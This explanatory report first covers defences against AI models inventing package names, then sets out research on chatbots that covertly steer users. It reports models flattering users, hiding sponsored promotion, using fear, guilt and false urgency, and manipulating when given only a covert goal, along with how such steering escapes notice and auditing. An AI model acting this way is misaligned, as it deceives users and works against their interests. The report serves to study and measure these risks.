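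Giving a model registry entries to read lowered the average rate of invented names for Python, Ruby and Rust. For JavaScript, it raised the rate in seven of eight models, by an average of 12.7 percentage points across all eight. Djire and colleagues suspect that the way they indexed or searched npm caused the increase. A company that added this defence without testing it in the programming language it uses could make the problem worse. After retraining, DeepSeek-Coder solved 45.7% of the problems on a standard programming test, down from 72.6%.

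Liu and colleagues' PackMonitor intervenes while the model is writing. When the model begins an install command, PackMonitor compares the letters of the package name so far with a list of valid packages. It then blocks every next token that could not lead to a name on the list, so the model cannot finish an invented name, even one it assigns a high probability. The rest of the code is unaffected, so the model's score on the programming test stayed the same. Answers took 7% to 28% longer.

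The zero means only that every package was on the list. If an attacker registered a name on PyPI last week and the list was copied this morning, PackMonitor lets the model recommend that package. It may also replace an invented name with the name of a real package that does the wrong job. Liu and colleagues tested it on Python install commands in chat, not on agents or the files where projects list the packages they need. Someone using a provider's hosted model can't add PackMonitor unless the provider allows control over each token.

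A simple existence check has the same weakness. Before anyone registers an invented name, the check correctly reports that the package doesn't exist, but so does the registry's own error message. Once an attacker has registered the name, the check reports that the package exists, which may make the programmer trust it more.

Many wrong names already belong to real packages, even without an attacker. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that Raj and Sahu's paper gives as examples of model errors and found a PyPI package for each. One, last updated in 2012, formats tables as text, though a programmer who got that name from a model would probably have wanted to extract tables from PDFs. Nothing suggests that the package is malicious. But it would pass a check that a package with that name exists, and its owner, or anyone who took over the owner's account, could change what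 it does.

Raj and Sahu therefore added a second check of a package's metadata, such as who maintains it and whether it links to a GitHub project. Their system flagged 179 package mentions. About half of the names did not exist, and the rest existed but had suspicious metadata. They first used a machine-learning classifier with ten features. A rule that flags any package with no listed maintainer or no GitHub link did just as well, with an average score of 0.99 against the classifier's 0.98, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms.

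Those scores rest on only two to 12 bad names for each model. Raj and Sahu also didn't check whether the existing packages they flagged were harmful or just obscure, so their result doesn't mean that squatters own half of the names models get wrong. New, legitimate packages often lack the same metadata and would set off false alarms. An attacker can easily add a GitHub link, and the researchers didn't test the rule against anyone who does this.

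An approved list is the strongest of these defences because it doesn't depend on whether a name exists. A company decides which packages its programmers and agents may install, and a name that an attacker registered last week is not among them. Someone has to review each new package, which causes delays, and a careless reviewer can still approve a bad one. For agents, the check must happen outside the model, before an install command runs. 張 describes a proposal of this kind from the Chinese technology company Tencent. The company could also give PackMonitor its approved list instead of a copy of the whole registry, so the model would recommend only packages the company allows.

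Registries can protect people who don't have a company's approved list, such as a student working alone. PyPI's existing rules blocked well over half of the Python names that Churilov reported, because they prohibit certain names and treat some spelling variants as the same name. A registry could also regularly ask popular models common programming questions and reserve the names they keep inventing. With 2,282 names from five models, this would be manageable for PyPI and npm.

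## Can a chatbot manipulate people without their noticing?

Experiments show that chatbots can change what people choose, write and think, often without their noticing, by giving answers that favour one side. A programmer can look up a suspicious package name in a registry, but there is no similar check for a slanted answer in which every statement is true. The effect is large when someone is already making a choice or writing about a subject, and much smaller when the chatbot has to bring the subject up itself.

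### How a chatbot can steer someone without lying

A chatbot that favours gas boilers can slant a comparison with heat pumps by selecting facts, such as telling a homeowner only about heat pump breakdowns. It can also list the boiler first or choose how to frame a fact. For example, it could call a heat pump that costs more to install but less to run "an expensive upgrade" or "an investment that pays for itself", and both descriptions may be accurate.

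Suggested wording affects people while they write. If the homeowner starts reviewing the new heat pump and the program suggests completing a sentence with a complaint about noise, the review may end up being about noise, even if the homeowner had meant to write about heating bills.

Flattery affects how people see themselves. A homeowner who has quarrelled with a neighbour about noise may ask a chatbot who was right, and a chatbot that always takes the user's side makes an apology less likely. Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree "sycophancy". In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments in which sycophancy made people less willing to repair such conflicts. They also note that users tend to prefer sycophantic chatbots to ones that push back.

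A recommendation can combine several of these methods, because the chatbot chooses which installers to mention to the homeowner, how to describe each one and which to call the best. Honest advisers make the same choices, and this is manipulation only if it bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason.

### Who supplies the slant

An operator can bias a chatbot's answers through its system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally don't see. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price after mild encouragement from the operator.

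An advertiser can pay the operator for influence. OpenAI sells advertisements in ChatGPT, which reaches 1.2 billion people a week according to the company's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, announces tests of "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that represent a business and that a user can talk to after clicking an advertisement. Users who click the advertisement can tell that a business is behind the conversation, but they would have no such sign if a payment changed ChatGPT's ordinary answers.

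Training can also produce a slant that nobody intended. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) point out in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* that a model trained on an unusual amount of text about certain products may steer shoppers towards them.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, measured an unintended slant in ordinary writing help. They asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the writer's paragraph, their notes or only their rating of the proposal. The writers could edit this version to reflect their opinion, but they changed it in only 23% of cases and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63%. Readers who didn't know how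 each paragraph was written rated the AI-assisted writers 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident.

Nobody had asked the models to make the writers seem more extreme, and most writers disliked the idea. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the effect. Generating several drafts and using a scoring program to pick one that distorted less worked better, but writers then accepted the text less often. A developer who tunes a model to please its users therefore has little incentive to remove this slant. These results concern how readers saw the writers, not whether the writers changed their own minds.

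### Grok's claims about South Africa

People noticed one of the best-known cases of political steering within a day. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics. Grok supplied them and then wrote at length about attacks on white farmers. SpaceDaily reports that when a user asked why it kept returning to the subject, Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to.

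A chatbot can hallucinate when it describes its own instructions, but in this case xAI confirmed much of what Grok had said. The company said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the change had bypassed the company's review process, and xAI promised new checks on what employees could alter. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

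If xAI's explanation is correct, this was a technical attack by an insider. If the company's management had ordered the change, users would have read the same replies. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders detect either kind of change, but not a slant that comes from training.

Users noticed because Grok brought up South Africa when they asked about baseball. If Grok had slanted only its answers to questions about South Africa, the replies would have been on topic, with nothing obviously out of place.

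### Writing with a slanted assistant

Much of the research on unnoticed influence began with a writing experiment. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post of at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two groups had an assistant, which used OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept its suggestions word by word. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media was good for society in one of these groups and bad in the other.

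Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media was good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. Some people probably followed the suggestions just to save time, since those who wrote fastest shifted the most towards the assistant's view. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task shifted significantly.

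They also gave different answers in a survey afterwards. Among people who had written alone, 35% agreed that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. Jakesch and colleagues reported shifts of 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. These shifts are fairly small, since a standard deviation is the usual spread of answers in a group. Because the comparison group wrote without an assistant, it is harder to separate the effect of the slant from the effect of having help. But help alone would not explain why the two assisted groups moved in opposite directions.

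Most participants did not notice the slant, even though judges found that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side. Only 10% of participants whose own view the assistant agreed with found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with. More than half of the second group still called it balanced and reasonable.

Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion". They doubt that good arguments explain the whole effect, because the assistant influenced people from their first sentence rather than gradually. They suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from their own behaviour, so that someone who has just written in praise of social media concludes that they must like it.

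For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying each person's writing session on screen, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. The assistant's suggestions often arrived before the writers had finished thinking of what to say, so they began judging its ideas instead of looking for their own. A topic that appeared in the suggestions was more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control, because they could always edit the result.

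This helps explain why the influence is hard to notice. A person who rejects a suggested sentence about cyberbullying has used their judgement but is now thinking about cyberbullying. Checking each sentence for accuracy wouldn't reveal what they might have written about otherwise.

### The sponsored-book experiment

People lose nothing by changing a survey answer, so such changes are weak evidence of what they would do in a shop. Werner and colleagues had people choose between two products with the help of a shopping assistant that secretly favoured one of them and had instructions not to lie. About 36% would have switched their choice if the assistant had favoured the other product, and 39% did not notice the steering. However, participants had only two products to choose from and received neither.

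*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes a more realistic test. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles and told them they would receive it. A fifth of the books were secretly and randomly designated as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time. One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

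| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

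By itself, replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference to how many shoppers chose a sponsored book, and neither did putting those books first. But when the researchers told the model to persuade, it steered about 39 more shoppers in every 100 to a sponsored book than the search page did. The results did not differ significantly between the five models.

When the chatbot hid its intent, this effect fell by about half. It still led about 18 more shoppers in every 100 to a sponsored book, and only 14.6% of the people who talked to it reported any bias. Those who did notice bias could usually name a promoted book, so people missed the promotion mostly because they didn't suspect bias.

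Salvi and colleagues also found that the chatbots described nearly every sponsored book in glowing terms and often presented it as a match for the shopper's tastes. They rarely made outright false claims about a book. The tactics most closely linked to success were warnings about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. A shopper who suspected a sales pitch would probably look for exaggerated praise and might not notice that the chatbot had been unenthusiastic about everything else. However, the researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, and shoppers who were easy to persuade may have led the chatbot to use more of them.

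When the chatbot tried to hide its intent, it described the other books more fully and tailored its pitch less to the reader. These changes seem to account for much of the drop in sponsored choices. A chatbot that treats the alternatives fairly enough to avoid suspicion gives up some of its most effective ways of persuading people.

After choosing, participants could keep their book or trade it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups, so people the chatbot had persuaded valued their books about as much as anyone else. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuading chatbot, and by 1.2 points in the search group, which could be chance.

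Most people who had kept their book still wanted it, which could mean that the steering did little harm. However, the sponsored books came from a list of well-liked titles and cost the participants nothing. Someone who takes a sponsored policy from an insurance comparison site could lose much more, and may not discover that it was unsuitable until they make a claim. The experiment covered a single session and one cheap product, so it is unknown how far the result applies to such decisions.

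### Eight weeks of hidden political argument

A much longer experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), found a far weaker effect. The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups.

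For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when there was a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or personal finances. The other groups used the chatbot without these instructions for eight weeks. At the end, people in one of these other groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

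The hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.305 to 0.412. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question as a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month. The hidden argument would have changed the result by about one percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero. The open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

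Many participants never encountered the hidden argument. After five weeks, only a third had discussed basic income with the chatbot, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 60% had had such a conversation. If the instructions had no effect on the other 40%, the average effect on the 60% was 0.034 divided by 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations.

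Velez and colleagues' own estimate is slightly higher, at 0.068. They count only people for whom the chatbot argued its assigned side at least once. The hidden instructions raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points. The estimate's confidence interval runs from zero to 0.136, so even its upper end is well below the effect of the open conversation.

The hidden group was also slightly more suspicious of the chatbot than people whose chatbot had no such instructions. Its members rated the chatbot about 0.13 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 higher on bias, and they were a little less willing to keep using it or recommend it. These averages don't show how many people worked out what was happening, but they suggest that a company could lose customers even with a restrained attempt at persuasion.

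### Why the two experiments differ

Everyone in the book experiment had come to choose a book. Few would have had a firm view on most of the thousands of titles, and the chatbot controlled which ones they saw and how it described them. The researchers recorded each person's choice straight away. In the political experiment, people already had an opinion and the chatbot had to argue against it. The chatbot also had to wait for a chance to bring up basic income, and it mentioned the topic in only about 3.4% of conversations.

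But settled opinions can't be the main reason for the small effect. Velez and colleagues picked basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, and one open conversation moved those views considerably.

Rarity doesn't fully explain the result either. Even among people the argument reached, the estimated effect was less than a fifth of the open conversation's. Velez and colleagues also used earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The top third of participants by this prediction had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third but changed their minds no more.

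A more likely explanation is that a passing remark persuades less than a discussion. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation in the hidden condition, where the conversation was about something else, and 212 words in the open condition, where basic income was the subject.

Another test in the same study supports this explanation. During the four weeks before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to be positive about it with some people and balanced with others. The positive version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The initial effect is about five times that of the hidden argument about basic income, and close to the 0.19 and 0.22 that Jakesch and colleagues found when people wrote about social media with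 a slanted assistant. The comparison is rough because the topics and methods differ, but both results suggest that a slant has more influence when the user is already thinking about the subject.

The operator of a shopping chatbot therefore has a much easier task than a company that wants to change votes, because customers already ask about products and expect a recommendation. A chatbot designed to discuss politics with people who asked about something else must either wait for an opening, as Velez and colleagues' did, or interrupt, as Grok did. People sometimes ask about politics directly. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

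Hidden persuasion could be more effective than it was in the political experiment. The researchers deliberately made the chatbot restrained and used only a prompt, without training the model to be more persuasive. A company could also slant its chatbot's answers on many subjects at once. But the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and added features to create openings for the argument, so it may have reached more people than it would in ordinary use.

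### What labels and disclosure achieved

In the book experiment, the researchers tested disclosure as a remedy for hidden influence. They warned one group that the chatbot would promote some products, and marked each of those products "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who saw no warning or labels. The difference was not statistically significant, but the standard errors are compatible with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about one, so disclosure may have helped somewhat. The comparison is also a little less reliable because the two groups took part about three weeks apart.

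The label identified the sponsored book, but the chatbot seems to have steered shoppers mostly through what it wrote about the other books. A shopper could read the label and still believe a warning that a rival book was slow and disappointing. Sometimes the chatbot presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested labels on a flattering chatbot. They had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some people saw no label, while others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first said that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with them when they were wrong, and the third further added that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

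The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels made people trust the chatbot less and find it less objective, but did not significantly change how strongly they believed they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change people's view of the chatbot without reducing its influence, and may give a false sense of protection.

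The gap between the two kinds of result is narrower than this suggests. The strongest label lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by a statistically significant 0.11 standard deviations. It lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09, which was not significant (the interval ran from a drop of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02). The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a small benefit, but it gives no support to a law that relies on the plain AI label.

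Warnings have also done little for people who write with AI. Röttger and colleagues told some writers that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, and made them acknowledge this before they edited the text and again before they chose a version. These writers edited no more often than the others and preferred the AI's version about as often. In a follow-up to the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, described in Scientific American, researchers warned people about the assistant's bias either before or after they wrote. Mor Naaman, who worked on both the original experiment and the follow-up, said that "nothing helped."

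Some kinds of suspicion seem to protect people. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue against popular misconceptions about economics, and it persuaded people less when they perceived it as politically biased. Recognising an attempt to persuade is evidently not enough, because Velez and colleagues' participants recognised the open conversation as persuasion and it still persuaded them. People may discount an argument more readily when they think it comes from a political opponent. If so, a warning about which side a chatbot's answers favour could work better than a general warning about bias, but it could also lead people to reject accurate information.

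Other remedies deal with the chatbot's answers. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could regularly ask it the same questions and look for changes. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating the part of a system that recommends products from the part that promotes them, or restricting the persuasive techniques a shopping chatbot may use. These measures would not depend on the customer noticing anything, but they would require the operator's cooperation or a law.

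A simpler defence may be for users to ask for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that such a request, about thirty tokens long, defeats sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table probably helps because it gives every option the same space and puts the prices side by side, so the chatbot can't easily neglect the alternatives. The method should suit flights, which have prices and arrival times to compare, but would be less useful for choosing a novel. The chatbot would also still decide which options to include.

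## How is manipulation by a model measured?

Most experiments on slanted chatbots record what people chose, wrote or believed afterwards. Counting how many sponsored books shoppers chose, for example, doesn't distinguish a chatbot that manipulated them from one that gave them good reasons, and it misses every attempt at manipulation that failed. Measuring manipulation therefore takes at least two numbers, one for what the model does and one for how people respond.

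### Why one number is not enough

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the attempt to bypass a person's judgement, and in their view manipulation always involves it, even when it fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests. Suppose a chatbot tells a homeowner that a caring parent would have ordered a heat pump by now. The homeowner suffers process harm but no outcome harm if they order nothing, or if the remark persuades them to buy a heat pump that turns out to save money.

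Outcomes alone cannot distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion. A survey would record the same change of mind whether a chatbot showed a homeowner accurate running costs or invented a deadline. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, notes that people often confuse persuasion with manipulation.

Akbulut and colleagues use propensity as a stand-in for process harm and efficacy as a stand-in for outcome harm. They call efficacy "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments may have caused some of the change it measures. The measure also doesn't record whether the change hurt anyone. Article 5 of the EU AI Act sets a threshold of significant harm. Researchers can't ethically inflict harm that serious, so a regulator would have to infer it from much smaller effects.

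### Fixed prompts, simulated users and real people

The easiest test is to send a model a fixed set of prompts and score its replies. DarkBench, by Kran and colleagues (2025), uses this method to test for manipulative design patterns such as flattery and tactics for keeping users in the conversation. Anyone can run such a test on the day a model comes out and compare its score with those of other models. But the score depends on how the prompts are worded. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the way users phrase a message affects how sycophantic the reply is. Its RealityTest benchmark, which tests whether AI systems admit to being AI, draws on the ways real users ask.

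A second model can also play the user over a longer conversation. Akbulut and colleagues created simulated users with high or low knowledge of the subject and high or low resistance to advice. Because no real person saw the replies, the researchers could give the tested model more hostile instructions than in an experiment with people. The model used manipulative techniques in 64.5% of its replies to simulated users when instructed to manipulate, and in 22.3% when given only a covert goal. Both rates were more than double those with real people, and the researchers say this is probably because simulated users behave differently. Simulation is therefore useful for finding which instructions lead a model to manipulate, but it is a poor guide to how often people will encounter manipulation.

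The simulations also included a condition that the experiments with people lacked, in which the model had no side to argue and only helped the user decide. In that condition, it used manipulative techniques in 1.9% of its replies. Giving the model a covert goal raised that rate about twelvefold, even though nobody had asked it to manipulate.

Only an experiment with people can measure how effective a model's manipulation is. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people either to talk to the persuasive chatbot or to join a control group, which shows what people would have done without it. Gausen, who works at AISI, explains in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that reading the model's replies is not enough, because the effect also depends on who the user is, how long they talk and where they meet the system. Gausen lists two further methods. Experts can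 try to provoke bad behaviour from the model, and a company can analyse its users' conversations after release. Those conversations are real, but without a control group it is hard to tell whether the chatbot changed people's minds.

### The Google DeepMind experiments

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants recruited through crowd-work platforms in the UK, the US and India. Each study covered one subject (public policy, finance or health) in one country.

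Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the US) between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one more powerful and the other less likely to cause side effects.

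The researchers then randomly divided the participants into three groups. The control group read information cards. The other two groups exchanged at least five messages with the chatbot, which had a covert goal of promoting one side. The chatbot was also instructed to use manipulative techniques with one group and not to invent information or deceive with the other. The cards were one-sided too, so all three groups received a slanted selection of arguments.

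Afterwards, participants gave their views again and made decisions that seemed to have real consequences. They could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group, stake an extra dollar on their chosen investments, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

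To measure propensity, a language model acting as a judge read every chatbot reply in the policy studies. It looked for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning another group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The researchers measured efficacy by counting two kinds of change. People who started on the opposite side counted if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who started neutral or in agreement counted if they moved at least half the remaining distance towards full agreement, for example from 60 to 80. These cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, since a move from 49 to 51 counts but a much larger move from 5 to 45 does not.

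### How large were the effects?

Akbulut and colleagues report efficacy as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Suppose 20 of 100 people in the control group change their minds, and 40 of 100 do so after talking to the chatbot. The odds of changing are 20 to 80, or 0.25, in the control group and 40 to 60, or about 0.67, in the chatbot group. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 2.67, although the share of people who changed their minds only doubled.

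The same thing happens with the real results. The largest odds ratio in the experiments, 4.76, was for people in the finance studies who already leaned towards the promoted fund. The share who moved much further towards it rose from 17% with the cards to 49% with the chatbot told to manipulate, which is slightly less than three times as many. This table converts the researchers' results into percentages of participants:

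| Outcome | Information cards | Chatbot with a covert goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
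| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbot was most effective in finance, where it also led more people to risk their bonus. The differences in donations and in payments for supplements were not statistically significant. In health, people who already preferred the promoted supplement were less likely to strengthen that view after talking to the chatbot with a covert goal than after reading the cards.

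Participants rated the covert-goal chatbot's knowledge 2.8 out of 5 in health, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy. They also found it more repetitive in health, which Akbulut and colleagues think may result from its safety training on health topics. The health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were also harder for the chatbot to outperform. The finance cards looked like analysts' opinions, and the policy cards looked like summaries of search results. Some of the difference between topics may therefore come from the cards rather than the chatbot.

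Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and policy, for example, participants in India were more willing to commit money but less likely to strengthen their views. These comparisons combined the people who read cards with those who used the chatbot, so they don't show whether the chatbot influenced participants more in one country than in another. Testing that would require comparing the chatbot with the cards within each country.

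### Do more manipulative techniques change more minds?

In the policy studies, the judge found manipulative cues in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the chatbot with only a covert goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning others. These are percentages of replies, and every participant received several. If each reply had an independent 8.8% chance of containing a cue, 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true share is likely lower than 37% but still above 8.8%.

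The chatbot told to manipulate used cues more than three times as often as the other chatbot. It changed the minds of 49% of its opponents on policy, compared with 46% for the other, and the difference was not significant. The researchers assigned people to the chatbots at random, so this is fairly good evidence that the number of cues does not predict success.

The evidence on individual cues is weaker. Participants tended to change less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned others or cast doubt on outside sources. However, the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting, which would make these appeals look less effective than they are. The researchers also tested many pairs of cues and outcomes without correcting for the chance findings this produces.

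In health, telling the chatbot to manipulate raised the share of its opponents who changed sides to 55%, from 41% when it had only a covert goal. The judge did not count manipulative cues in those conversations, so it is unclear what made the difference. A developer therefore can't use the number of manipulative cues as proof of how much influence a model has.

### How far can these measurements be trusted?

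The judge was 94.8% accurate on clear examples. On a set of replies that the researchers chose for their difficulty, it agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time, and the raters confirmed about 70% of the cues it reported. If raters confirmed the same share of cues in the policy conversations, the 8.8% figure would fall to about 6%, before adding any cues the judge missed. The judge probably did better overall than it did on these difficult replies.

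Akbulut and colleagues also asked experts to label a few of the hard cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the experts' agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.05 with the ordinary raters. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge is closer to expert opinion. But 0.15 is very low, and the more basic problem may be that people disagree about what counts as manipulation in borderline cases.

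The eight cues also miss much implicit manipulation. A chatbot that described three heat pump breakdowns and never mentioned boiler repairs would score zero, provided it didn't exaggerate the danger. The researchers instructed both chatbots to favour one side, so slanted selection of facts was part of every conversation, but the judge did not check for it. The 8.8% figure therefore measures pressure and misrepresentation better than it measures slant.

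The efficacy results have different weaknesses. Participants risked a few dollars at most, and someone investing their savings might be more careful. The researchers also did not allow participants to leave the browser window, because a search would have revealed that the campaign groups were fictitious. A real investor could look up the fund. Participants were paid to complete five exchanges with the chatbot, but ordinary users may not talk to one for that long. In the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, hidden persuasion had little effect.

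The control group poses another problem because its members never talked to a chatbot. The people who did may have changed their minds because of manipulation, because of honest arguments, or because a conversation held their attention better than six cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking through the details helped people engage with the finance task. To isolate the effect of manipulation, the study would need another group whose chatbot argued openly for the same side, using only sound reasons.

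### What AISI's experiments add

Over two years, AISI has run dozens of studies of how AI influences people, with over 80,000 participants in total (*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?*, 2026). In two recent sets of experiments, the control group talked to a chatbot about a neutral subject, which removes the effect of merely having a conversation. But the control group received no arguments on the issue, so the measured effect includes everything the persuasive chatbot told people. Google DeepMind's experiments measure only what a chatbot adds to the effect of reading one-sided material, so the results are not directly comparable.

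AISI's researchers have also measured real decisions. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues recruited 14,779 British adults and had chatbots encourage them to sign one of eight genuine petitions. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Talking to the persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

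The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. In the second study, telling the chatbot to give people information about the issue was among the best strategies for increasing support for a petition, but the worst of eight for getting people to sign it. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies. The changes of opinion came mostly from people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. With only 15 versions in one study and eight in the other, the researchers could have missed a moderate link between the two effects. Still, a company that tested its model only with opinion surveys could easily underestimate how well it gets people to act.

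An effect of several percentage points is hard to interpret without a comparison. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They paid the debaters to research the issues and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

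The researchers then tested whether the AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its replies. The models had been writing almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Removing a suspected cause in this way gives much better evidence than looking for features that successful conversations share. However, the models had instructions to persuade by providing information, so their success measures persuasion rather than manipulation.

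Some effects appear only over time. Gausen describes a month-long experiment in which 3,500 people used chatbots that encouraged a personal relationship with them to different degrees. The researchers set the strength of this tendency with steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity. Over the month, people sought more of the chatbots' company but enjoyed it less. They became most attached to chatbots with a moderate tendency, which an experiment comparing only the weakest and strongest versions would not have shown.

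### Tests of the newest models

Experiments with people take longer than automated tests, and models change quickly. Linch (2026) writes in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that it is surprisingly difficult to know how persuasive AI is now, or even how persuasive it was three months ago. The AISI experiments included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are all older than the leading models of December 2026. A developer deciding whether a new model reaches a manipulation threshold may therefore have current figures for propensity but only older ones for efficacy.

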